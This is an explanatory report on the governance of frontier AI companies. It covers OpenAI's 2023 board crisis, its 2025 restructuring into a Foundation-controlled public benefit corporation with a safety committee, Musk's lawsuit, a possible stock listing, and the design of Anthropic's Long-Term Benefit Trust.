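A threat to resign is usually weak because each person who carries it out must bear the loss of income and the search for work alone. Microsoft's offer removed those burdens for everyone at once, and signatories could see from the letter that colleagues would leave too. Altman's side also expected to be able to continue the same work. In his midnight texts he told Murati that if the effort to win OpenAI back failed, "we have a new thing and the compute and the ip".

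The prospect of staff leaving for Microsoft put the directors in a worse position than a loss of money would have. In principle, a charity with a duty to humanity can let its company collapse if the company has become dangerous. Murati texted Altman on the Sunday that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". But if everyone left for Microsoft, they would continue the same research on the same computers, inside a listed company that no charity controlled. The directors would have kept their formal mission but lost any influence over the technology. On this view, giving in was defensible even for a director who cared only about the mission.

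Microsoft probably also had a say in the alternative, merging OpenAI into Anthropic, although it had no seat on the board and no vote on the chief executive. GeekWire found that the 2019 partnership terms required investors to approve "Major Decisions", including mergers, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of the investors' money, enough for an effective veto. If those terms still applied in 2023, as a Microsoft executive's later testimony suggests, the directors would have needed consent for the merger from Microsoft, a competitor of Anthropic.

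The directors weakened their position by choosing a successor, Murati, who did not support the decision. She had complained to them about Altman's conduct, and they seem to have mistaken this for a willingness to replace him. According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to legitimise the decision before she would serve, and did not see that her own support would legitimise it. Toner told the court that Murati had been waiting for the wind to settle and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati remembers it differently. In June 2026 she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly to bring Altman back.

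The directors also gave the staff only a one-sentence explanation, although they had a long document of allegations. Some of this reticence may have protected their sources, who were executives still working at the company and did not volunteer to speak. Meanwhile, Altman and Brockman were speaking to the staff. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of the two men calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". For most of the weekend, employees heard Altman and Brockman's account and almost nothing from the directors.

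In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, Altman said that the board had been legally able to fire him, but that "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this its own kind of governance failure, California Insider reports. His lawyer then had him clarify that the outgoing board had itself rehired him and appointed the new directors. His return was therefore as lawful as his dismissal, and the old directors used their formal power to hand over control.

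### Amoral drift or a bungled dismissal

*Amoral Drift* has the most developed theory of why this happened. It focuses on "superstakeholders", the staff and suppliers whom OpenAI paid partly in claims on its future profits because a young company has little else to offer. Employees who receive only a salary have some reason to prefer a cautious employer that will still exist in five years. Those with large equity stakes gain from risky and profitable choices, and skilled AI researchers need not fear unemployment if those choices go wrong. The people with the most to gain from growth could therefore also cripple OpenAI by leaving. The article concludes that AI companies, by guarding against shareholders, "may have solved for the wrong variable". If that is right, a politer and better-prepared board would have met much the same resistance.

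Some of the evidence fits amoral drift, which is supposed to pull a company from its purpose toward profit. The share sale involved a lot of money, and the investors were threatening to withdraw from it. Other facts fit badly. The directors were not trying to stop a profitable product when they dismissed Altman. Sutskever, who built the case against him, was himself a large shareholder, whose stake was worth about $5 billion by November 2025. He said he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed, but he could have meant to protect the mission, his colleagues, his shares or all of them. The staff's signatures are just as ambiguous, because Microsoft's promise of equal pay made signing equally low-risk for people who cared about money and for people who wanted to go on working with the same colleagues.

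The rival explanation is that the board handled the dismissal badly. Before the deal was done, MacLellan (2023) wrote of directors "massively bungling a CEO's firing", and Nadella told the court that their handling was "amateur city". WilmerHale's findings about haste and lack of notice are consistent with this explanation. On this account, the directors could have won if they had lined up a committed successor, explained the decision properly on the Friday and spoken to Microsoft beforehand.

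The directors probably could not have done all of this. Even without warning, Altman had Microsoft, the investors and most of the staff behind him within three days. If the directors had consulted Microsoft or opened a formal inquiry a month earlier, he could have begun the same campaign while he still ran the company. Secrecy was a reasonable precaution, and it ruled out much of the preparation that their critics recommend. But the directors could still have privately drafted an explanation that named incidents without naming sources, and failing to do so was probably their clearest mistake.

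The two theories also overlap. *Amoral Drift* suggests that the board "miscalculated, or misread" the power of staff and suppliers, which is a criticism of its execution. Better execution might have split the staff, and Shear could perhaps have run the company with half its researchers. Even then, he would have depended on computing from a supplier that wanted Altman back. Most boards that mishandle a dismissal have a difficult few weeks but still get a new chief executive, because no single outsider is both able and willing to hire the entire workforce within days. Bad execution explains why the opposition was so united, but the opposition's power came from the way OpenAI had paid for its staff and computing.

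### New directors, same structure

The board's membership changed almost completely within four months:

| Date | Directors |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2023 | Brockman (chair), Altman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| November 18, 2023 | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| After the November 21 agreement | Taylor (chair), Summers, D'Angelo |
| March 2024 | Taylor (chair), Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |

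Only D'Angelo sat on the board throughout. Altman regained his seat on the day OpenAI published the review. Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, in the November texts. Musk's lawyers overstated the case when they treated those texts as proof that Microsoft had chosen the charity's board. Altman got Summers onto the board over Smith's objection, and Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Still, Microsoft's executives had a chance to object to candidates, which no other outsider is known to have had, and they used it against people with ties to their competitors.

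Musk's lawyer asked why none of the board candidates Nadella had suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried because the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, which prepared for the risks of AGI. The change of directors may have contributed, but she also described a longer shift from research to products that had begun before the board changed.

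In March 2024 the new board adopted governance guidelines and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, and created a committee on mission and strategy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline partly fixes the old board's dependence on the chief executive for information. OpenAI's list of key improvements did not include a succession plan or a second supplier of computing.

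OpenAI's legal structure did not change. A nonprofit board still controlled the fast-growing business, as the Los Angeles Times noted that month in *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). A majority of directors could still dismiss the chief executive without asking investors or staff, and Microsoft had to approve any change to the structure.

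## OpenAI's restructuring and the Musk lawsuit, 2024–2026

In October 2024, OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $157 billion, on terms that would turn the investment into debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit form. Unlike shareholders, lenders can demand their money back if a company does badly. In March 2025, OpenAI announced another round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank. According to iTiger's *OpenAI Dials Back Conversion Plan, Nonprofit to Retain Control*, this money also depended on OpenAI converting by the end of the year.

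OpenAI had suffered no new failure, and its directors could legally have refused to convert, but the company would then have owed billions of dollars that it needed for computing. The restructuring therefore falls between deliberate redesign and crisis-driven reform, and the investors' deadlines explain much of what happened over the next year.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news of the planned conversion. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI is based. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which the Delaware Department of Justice described in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity" (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

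OpenAI published its plan on December 27. Its for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares, and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. It would be wealthy but would no longer control the company. Altman had shown Microsoft a plan with the same aim almost three years earlier.

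OpenAI (2024) gave two reasons for restructuring. Investors at this scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", and the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. The second reason was accurate, but the 2019 structure was designed to limit the board in this way. Investors' contracts had warned them that the mission came before their returns.

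The plan would also have left the attorneys general, who oversee charities, with little say over the business, so only shareholders could have sued if the company neglected its public purpose.

Opponents therefore wrote to the attorneys general. On April 9, 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Two weeks later, Goldman (2025) reported on an open letter in which more than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees, asked both attorneys general to intervene. The signatories argued that the company was about to buy its way out of its nonprofit's control. On May 15, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then, OpenAI had dropped the part of the plan the petitioners disliked most.

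### The May 2025 reversal

On May 5, board chair Bret Taylor announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI credited conversations with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Jennings's office attributed the change to its "engagement and prompting", and the timing supports this. Neither attorney general could forbid the conversion outright, but either could sue, and a lawsuit might well have outlasted SoftBank's deadline. The investors' terms, which were meant to push OpenAI out of its old structure, also made it expensive for OpenAI to fight the officials who objected.

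OpenAI's management may have had its own reason to keep the nonprofit in charge, since a charity whose directors get along with the chief executive is good protection against a hostile bidder. In February 2025, while Musk was trying to take over the company, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites this report and notes that founders commonly use such rights to entrench themselves.

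The May plan still removed the cap on investors' profits. Altman told staff that it was "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler", in which everyone would hold stock. He also said that SoftBank's money would still be available. If so, investors cared more about removing the cap than about who appointed the directors, which would explain why the attorneys general prevailed on control but not on profits.

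### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company's shares (worth about $130 billion), Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

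The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 17% a year. The further the price exceeds that target, the more shares the Foundation gets.

The Foundation's power to appoint the board comes from a separate type of share, Class N common stock, and doesn't depend on any of these percentages. Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the nonprofit, the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, for as long as the Foundation holds Class N stock.

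The Foundation could lose half its ownership share and still control the company. Based on the October 2025 figures, the company was worth $500 billion. If it sold another $500 billion of new shares to investors and the Foundation bought none, the company would be worth $1 trillion and the Foundation's share would fall from 26% to 13%. The Foundation's stake would still be worth $130 billion, and it would still appoint every director. Under the December 2024 plan, a 26% holder would have had only the ordinary influence of a minority shareholder.

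Selling shares does weaken the Foundation in one respect. Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, and a smaller Foundation stake makes it easier to pass such a vote against the Foundation's wishes. Shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation still picks the replacements. The table assumes that each ordinary share carries one vote.

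| Foundation's ordinary shares | Directors it appoints | Share of all other votes needed to remove a director it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | All | 90% |
| 13% | All | 77% |
| None, with Class N stock kept | All | 67% |

The Foundation's actual stake is probably now slightly further down this table. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all the money bought new shares and the Foundation bought none, its stake fell from 26% to about 22%, and the share of other votes needed fell from 90% to about 86%.

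The Class N stock also lets the Foundation veto certain decisions. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the stated mission, sell its main assets, issue more Class N stock, or change the charter or bylaws in ways that specifically harm the Foundation's rights. It also needs approval to create most new shares that could vote for directors, with an exception for one class that it may issue in acquisitions.

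Microsoft, whose approval OpenAI needed, received commercial concessions as well as shares. Fortune (2025) reported that its rights to OpenAI's technology now run to 2032, although its access to confidential research methods ends in 2030 or when OpenAI reaches AGI, whichever comes first. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, which reduces the dependence on a single supplier that weakened the board in 2023. However, Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI, so the nonprofit lost its option of keeping AGI off the market.

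### The Safety and Security Committee

The most specific power the Foundation kept is to stop a product. It belongs to a committee that OpenAI (2024) set up in May 2024 with Altman among its first four members. He left the committee that September, when the board gave it its present authority in a written resolution. The chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

The committee reviews how OpenAI handles safety and security as it develops and releases models. It can demand extra safeguards, or delay or halt a release, even when the company's tests find that the risk falls below the threshold in its own safety rules and it would normally release the model. The memorandum also obliges the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

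On safety and security, the company's own directors must consider only the mission, without the balancing of interests that the law normally requires of a PBC's directors. A director who votes to release a model of doubtful safety because a competitor is about to launch its own, or because the quarter's revenue depends on it, violates the company's charter.

The rule's effect depends largely on which decisions count as safety decisions. Not For Private Gain calls it unfortunate that the rule does not cover other areas where commercial interests and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying. OpenAI could also present a budget that gives safety researchers too little computing power as an ordinary business matter. The September 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority is not public, so outsiders cannot check which decisions that authority covers.

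The old board learned about the company mainly from the people it supervised, a problem the attorneys general tried to address. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors receive. The company must also give the Foundation staff, research and technology free of charge when it reasonably needs them, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This improves on 2019, when the nonprofit had no right to any help. But Kolter still sees much the same material that management prepares for the company's directors, and Not For Private Gain doubts that part-time directors could oversee thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own.

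Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. His appointment restores some of the safety experience the board lost when its membership changed in 2023.

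### The same people on two boards

Before the 2026 appointments, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". It also means that the Foundation's directors would have to discipline themselves in order to discipline the company's board.

The seven people who sit on both boards owe different duties in each role. As Foundation directors they serve the mission and the public. As company directors they must also weigh shareholders' returns, except in decisions about safety and security. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on the difference. The company's chief compliance officer gives this training with outside lawyers, even though the course is about not putting the company first. The lawyer who signed the memorandum for the nonprofit worked for one of the nonprofit's for-profit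 subsidiaries.

Not For Private Gain concludes that if most directors end up loyal to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss them becomes "effectively meaningless". The power would then mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

Delaware and California both asked for slightly more separation between the two boards within a year. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the company's board. Christiano fills the second place because he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. California's wording was slightly stricter because it called for at least one "current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano was not a director when the state signed. His appointment serves the condition's purpose whether or not it meets that wording. In July 2026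 the OpenAI Foundation appointed two executives to both boards, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY, so the number of people on both boards also grew.

A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not managers or employees and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides who meets this test.

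### What the two states can enforce

California's agreement is a contract, and neither side can end it without the other's consent. If they disagree, a court in San Francisco decides. Its main tools are the following:

- The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California.
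- The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a proposal and send the Foundation the bill.
- Members of the Foundation's mission committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, a stricter duty than Delaware sets for PBCs.

Delaware also requires advance notice of significant governance changes, but this requirement does not give the state a veto. If the Foundation's board decided to give up its Class N stock, which it is free to do, California would presumably have 21 days to persuade it otherwise or go to court. In court, the attorney general would have to argue that the directors had breached their duty to the mission, a much harder case than showing that OpenAI broke a specific promise.

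The agreement gives the attorneys general a more active role in supervising a charity that now has fewer powers. The charity previously managed the entire business, at least in theory, but the attorneys general rarely had reason to look inside. They now have regular meetings, a list of written commitments and an agreed court. The headline of CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) nonetheless quotes critics who thought the deal was "full of holes".

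OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to help a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, instead of competing with it. That promise survived the restructuring in a weaker form. The company has adopted the charter as the principles for carrying out its mission, and an attorney in Jennings's office called this one of the key concessions. But the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, and according to Not For Private Gain, it would have to be there to bind the company.

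### Did the nonprofit keep control?

Supporters of the deal take the formal powers at face value. Delaware senator Chris Coons said in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) that a nonprofit focused on Americans' best interests remained in control, while the company gained the flexibility to compete. Taylor made the same case in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), adding that the Foundation now had a direct path to large resources before AGI arrived.

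No investor can buy the right to appoint directors. The safety committee's power to stop a release is now explicit, which it was not in 2019. The attorneys general can sue if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the control of OpenAI's nonprofit "illusory", telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. He overlooked the directors' attempt to do so in November 2023, but because they failed, the episode supports his argument overall. Employees now hold ordinary shares whose value has no ceiling, so they have at least as much reason as before to resist a board that slows the company down. The restructuring defined the nonprofit's powers more clearly but did little about the threat of mass resignation that defeated the old board.

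The nonprofit also lost some of its legal power. It used to control the entity that managed the business, so in principle it could overrule any decision. It can now appoint and dismiss directors, veto a short list of changes and intervene on safety. The company's board makes the final decisions on pricing, hiring, political spending and data centre purchases.

### Was the charity's claim sold too cheaply?

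Before the restructuring, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the company's equity and the right to all profit above investors' caps. In January 2025, press reports put the stake under discussion at about $30 billion, or 9–19% of the company, depending on the valuation. The Foundation received 26% and the warrant, so the 2025 negotiations ended much better for the charity than they might have.

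Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the price was too low. He argued that a sale at market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares, because it was giving up its claim on the trillions the company could make if AGI goes well.

The dispute is about which claim is worth more, and that depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. This example again assumes that the company's overall cap was exactly $250 billion, and it leaves out the nonprofit's small equity stake and the warrant. The old claim was then worth everything OpenAI pays out beyond the cap, and the new stake is worth 26% of all payouts. The two are equal when payouts total about $338 billion. At $200 billion, the old claim is worth nothing and the new stake $52 billion. At $1 trillion, the old claim is worth $750 billion and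 the new stake $260 billion.

The prices investors paid in 2025 make sense only if OpenAI eventually distributes far more than $338 billion, which supports Mowshowitz's argument. But Microsoft's limit was rising by 20% a year, which raised the threshold. If the true threshold were $1 trillion, the nonprofit's new stake would be worth more than its old claim until payouts reached about $1.35 trillion. The 2025 prices were also for shares without a cap. If OpenAI had kept the cap, some investors would not have invested, and the nonprofit might have held a larger claim on a smaller company.

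Outsiders cannot check whether the terms were fair to the nonprofit, because OpenAI has not disclosed the profit caps in force just before the restructuring or the full terms of the warrant. They have to rely on the judgment of those involved. Both sides of the negotiation had financial advisers, the board approved the terms unanimously, and California's decision not to object relied on OpenAI's statement that the terms were fair or reasonable to the nonprofit from a financial point of view. The newsletter Obsolete described the outcome as regulators letting the company "kill its profit caps", with some conditions.

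### The Foundation's money

The first tax filing since the restructuring gives a clue to the value of the warrant. According to a New York Times report on the filing, which the paper obtained, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation held company equity worth about $140.2 billion at the end of 2025. It also held rights to shares worth another $26.8 billion, presumably the warrant. It had begun that year with about $14 million on hand. If its ordinary stake was still 26%, the two holdings together amounted to about 31% of the company's value, well short of Mowshowitz's half.

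The total of $167 billion made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. The figure is probably much higher now. OpenAI raised $15 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which cites CNBC. A stake of about 22% would be worth roughly $275 billion at that valuation.

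The Foundation has given away very little of this so far. Its 2025 grants totaled about $41 million, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets. Nearly all of that was a single $40.5 million round of grants to 208 American nonprofits. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) described the round as supporting work such as technology training for young people and mental health care for veterans. American law requires private foundations to distribute roughly $50 per $1,000 of assets each year, but the rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is not a private foundation.

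The comparison is somewhat unfair for 2025, since the nonprofit had received the shares only two months before the year ended. It had also been nearly dormant for years. Newsday reported that its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after the for-profit subsidiary took over the research. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million, according to OpenAI's tax form for that year.

The OpenAI Foundation's grants grew in 2026. In March it pledged to give $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). According to 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, the Foundation had approved commitments of that size over eight months by early December and paid out several hundred million dollars. It has promised $25 billion in all for curing diseases and for technical defences against AI's risks, but it set no date for spending the money when it announced the sum.

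Almost all the Foundation's wealth is in shares of the company it supervises, which creates a conflict of interest. If the safety committee halts an important model, the charity's assets shrink. The warrant adds to this conflict because it pays out only if the share price grows very fast, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it could tilt the committee toward speed. The Foundation's grants create a milder conflict, since research into AI's risks may find faults in OpenAI's own products. By January 2026, other nonprofits were raising concerns about the Foundation's independence and accountability, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who specialises in nonprofits, told Fortune that people tend to focus on the money, but that it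 is equally important to ask whether the product itself serves humanity as the founders intended.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024, and later added Microsoft, accusing them of "stealing a charity". He argued that he had given about $38 million to a nonprofit research laboratory and that the defendants had turned it into a business that enriched them. He also claimed that the partnership with Microsoft broke the original agreement and that Altman had been dishonest with him.

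Musk asked for damages and an order unwinding OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure. Mondaq's *When Timing Controls The Outcome* puts the damages he claimed at more than $150 billion. This is almost 4,000 times what he gave, so the sum must have reflected the defendants' gains rather than his losses. The order would have thrown the agreements with the attorneys general into doubt.

OpenAI answered that Musk had made a charitable donation, which does not entitle the donor to a share of anything, and that he had known about the shift toward a for-profit model without objecting. His 2017 emails proposing to lead a for-profit OpenAI himself helped this defence, as did his founding of a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

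The trial began in April 2026 in Oakland, California, and the jury returned its verdict on May 18 after deliberating for less than two hours. It found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it.

The jurors concluded that any harm to Musk had occurred before the cut-off dates set by the statutes of limitations, which meant he had sued too late. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives those dates as August 2021 for the first of his three counts, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third. The finding is understandable, because OpenAI had publicly announced its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and had accepted $3 billion from Microsoft by March 2021. Microsoft's $10 billion investment of January 2023 came after all three dates, but the jurors evidently did not treat it as a new injury.

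Because the jury stopped there, nobody has ruled on whether the founders made Musk a binding promise, whether they broke it or whether anyone profited improperly. Musk dismissed the result as a matter of timing, and it did leave the merits undecided, but he is wrong to claim that everyone who followed the case in detail agrees that Altman and Brockman enriched themselves by stealing a charity. OpenAI's lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, also went beyond the verdict in calling the suit an after-the-fact contrivance. The trial put a great deal of testimony and private correspondence on the public record, which is the main reason outsiders know as much as they do about OpenAI's early years and the crisis of 2023.

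Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, saying the outcome would set "a precedent to loot charities". In late July 2026 International Business Times still described the appeal as a vow, and there seems to be no public report of a filing since. The deadline to appeal a federal civil case is normally 30 days after the final judgment, although post-trial motions can extend it. Some headlines about an appeal that summer concerned a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres by hiring xAI employees. The lower court had dismissed that case twice.

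Even a successful appeal on timing would probably lead only to another trial. So far, the attorneys general are the only officials who have examined whether the restructuring treated the charity fairly, and they did so through negotiation, without a public hearing of the evidence.

### What a stock market listing would change

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement (S-1) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the first formal step toward selling shares to the public. AP (2026) reported that this came a week after its rival Anthropic disclosed a similar step. A confidential submission lets the regulator comment before the public sees the company's accounts, and it does not commit the company to a listing.

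OpenAI has not gone public. It had planned to list in autumn 2026 but postponed, citing growing public concern about the risks of rapidly advancing AI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that some experts suspect it also feared how public investors would value its losses. Altman has suggested that a listing is unlikely before 2027, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. In November 2026 Brockman said that OpenAI wanted to go public when the time was right and that he felt "extremely good about the business", as Ryan reports in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. The company expects to spend $278 billion more than it brings in between 2026 and 2030. It projects that the money it raised in March will run out in 2028, so it will have to find new investors.

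Going public would not by itself end the Foundation's control of OpenAI. The right to appoint directors comes with the Class N stock, and California's memorandum does not make that right expire when the company lists or when the Foundation's stake falls below some level. Under the memorandum's wording, the Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares to pay for grants and still appoint the whole board. Inside Philanthropy calls a charity steering a company through a listing "an unusual arrangement", and it would be more unusual if the charity no longer had money at stake in the company.

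If it went public, OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company, meaning one in which a single holder can elect most of the directors. Stock exchanges exempt such companies from some rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent. California's memorandum removes most of that exemption by requiring OpenAI to have a majority of independent directors and fully independent audit, pay and nominating committees.

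The Foundation's board would face pressure to give up its Class N stock. New shareholders might pay more for a company whose directors they could elect, and the banks selling the shares might say so. The board could give up the stock with 21 days' notice to California, and most of the directors voting would also sit on the board of the company whose share price was at issue.

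## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock listing

Anthropic's founders worked under OpenAI's first governance structure before they designed their own. All seven came from OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of OpenAI's charter, according to TIME. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that they left over disagreements about AI safety. They founded Anthropic in early 2021.

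Anthropic's founders set it up as a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary investors and no charity above it. They added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who own no part of the company but can elect most of its directors. The trustees held that right for 17 months before the directors they chose made up a majority of the board, and they lost that majority within weeks.

### Why the founders wanted trustees

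Anthropic's 2023 account of the design, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, starts from the good and bad effects a company has on outsiders. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the general public cannot. Anthropic thought that AI might have larger effects of this kind than any earlier technology, and that laws and social norms had not caught up with it.

The founders' most concrete worry was that investors or competitors would push them into releasing a model before they were sure it was safe. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that a company clearly benefits economically from having the best model on the market for longer, but that more time to test gives its safety researchers more confidence.

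PBC status legally allowed the directors to delay a launch but gave them no reason to do so. Israel called this "a flexibility, not a mandate". Shareholders would still elect the directors, so the founders wanted some directors to answer to people who would not profit from an early release.

The objections Anthropic's founders had to OpenAI's structure are harder to document. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and former OpenAI policy adviser who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* that stability was key and that the founders "don't want their company to fall apart". She said this after OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman, so hindsight may have led her to emphasize stability more.

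The design predates that crisis. Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first investment round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company looked for trustees and had lawyers search the plan for weaknesses. It counts as a deliberate redesign by people who had seen another company's structure from the inside.

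### The design of 2023

Two partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini and a Yale law professor drafted the trust, and they explain its legal form in Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In most trusts, trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries. Its trustees must pursue a purpose instead, and that purpose matches the company's: to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. (The 2021 charter had spoken of humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", as Willison (2026) found.)

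The trustees must use their powers to make sure Anthropic strikes the balance that the law already requires of a PBC's directors. They do not have to put safety ahead of profit. The trust adds a group of people with no financial stake in the outcome who can replace directors for striking that balance badly.

The trust has five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, though they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Each serves a one-year term so that the others must regularly decide whether to keep them.

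The trust's power comes from Class T shares, which Anthropic created when it closed its Series C funding round in 2023. These shares carry almost no claim on profits but give the trustees the right to elect and remove certain directors. The same negotiation also created a board seat for investors who bought Series C and later shares.

The trustees started with the right to elect one of five directors, rising to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. A comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the rule for the last step, under which the trust would gain its majority on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. TIME, which saw the incorporation documents, reported that the fundraising condition was met first and that the trust would have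 the right to three seats in November 2024. The board must therefore have recorded the $6 billion around March 2024. Anthropic explained the delay by saying that a young company works best with simple governance and that its effects on society grow as it matures. It also wanted time to correct an untried design.

The trustees have two further tools:

- **Advance notice.** Anthropic must warn them before certain major actions, including the transfer of shares with at least half the voting power or of a sufficiently capable model. For the share transfer, the notice period in the charter's earlier version was five calendar days. OpenAI's nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days.
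- **Information.** They may ask for whatever information and resources are reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or when a request would cost far more than the trust could gain from it.

The trustees' right to information improves on OpenAI's 2019 structure, which gave its directors no comparable right. But trustees have to know what to ask for, which may be difficult when they have full-time jobs elsewhere.

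### Could the trust dismiss the chief executive?

During Altman's five-day absence from OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. A spokesperson told TheWrap soon afterwards that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", even after it had chosen three of the five directors. The company's registration statement for its stock listing also gave the trust no direct power to do so, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

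This is accurate but less reassuring than it sounds. The trustees can replace the directors they elected with others who would dismiss the chief executive, which takes two steps instead of one. When asked whether Anthropic could have its own version of the Altman affair, Hadfield answered, "Yes, I think we could."

Anthropic's design does have one advantage in such a crisis, because its trustees and shareholders could each remove the directors they had chosen. OpenAI's directors in 2023 answered to nobody, so no one could overrule them if they made a mistake.

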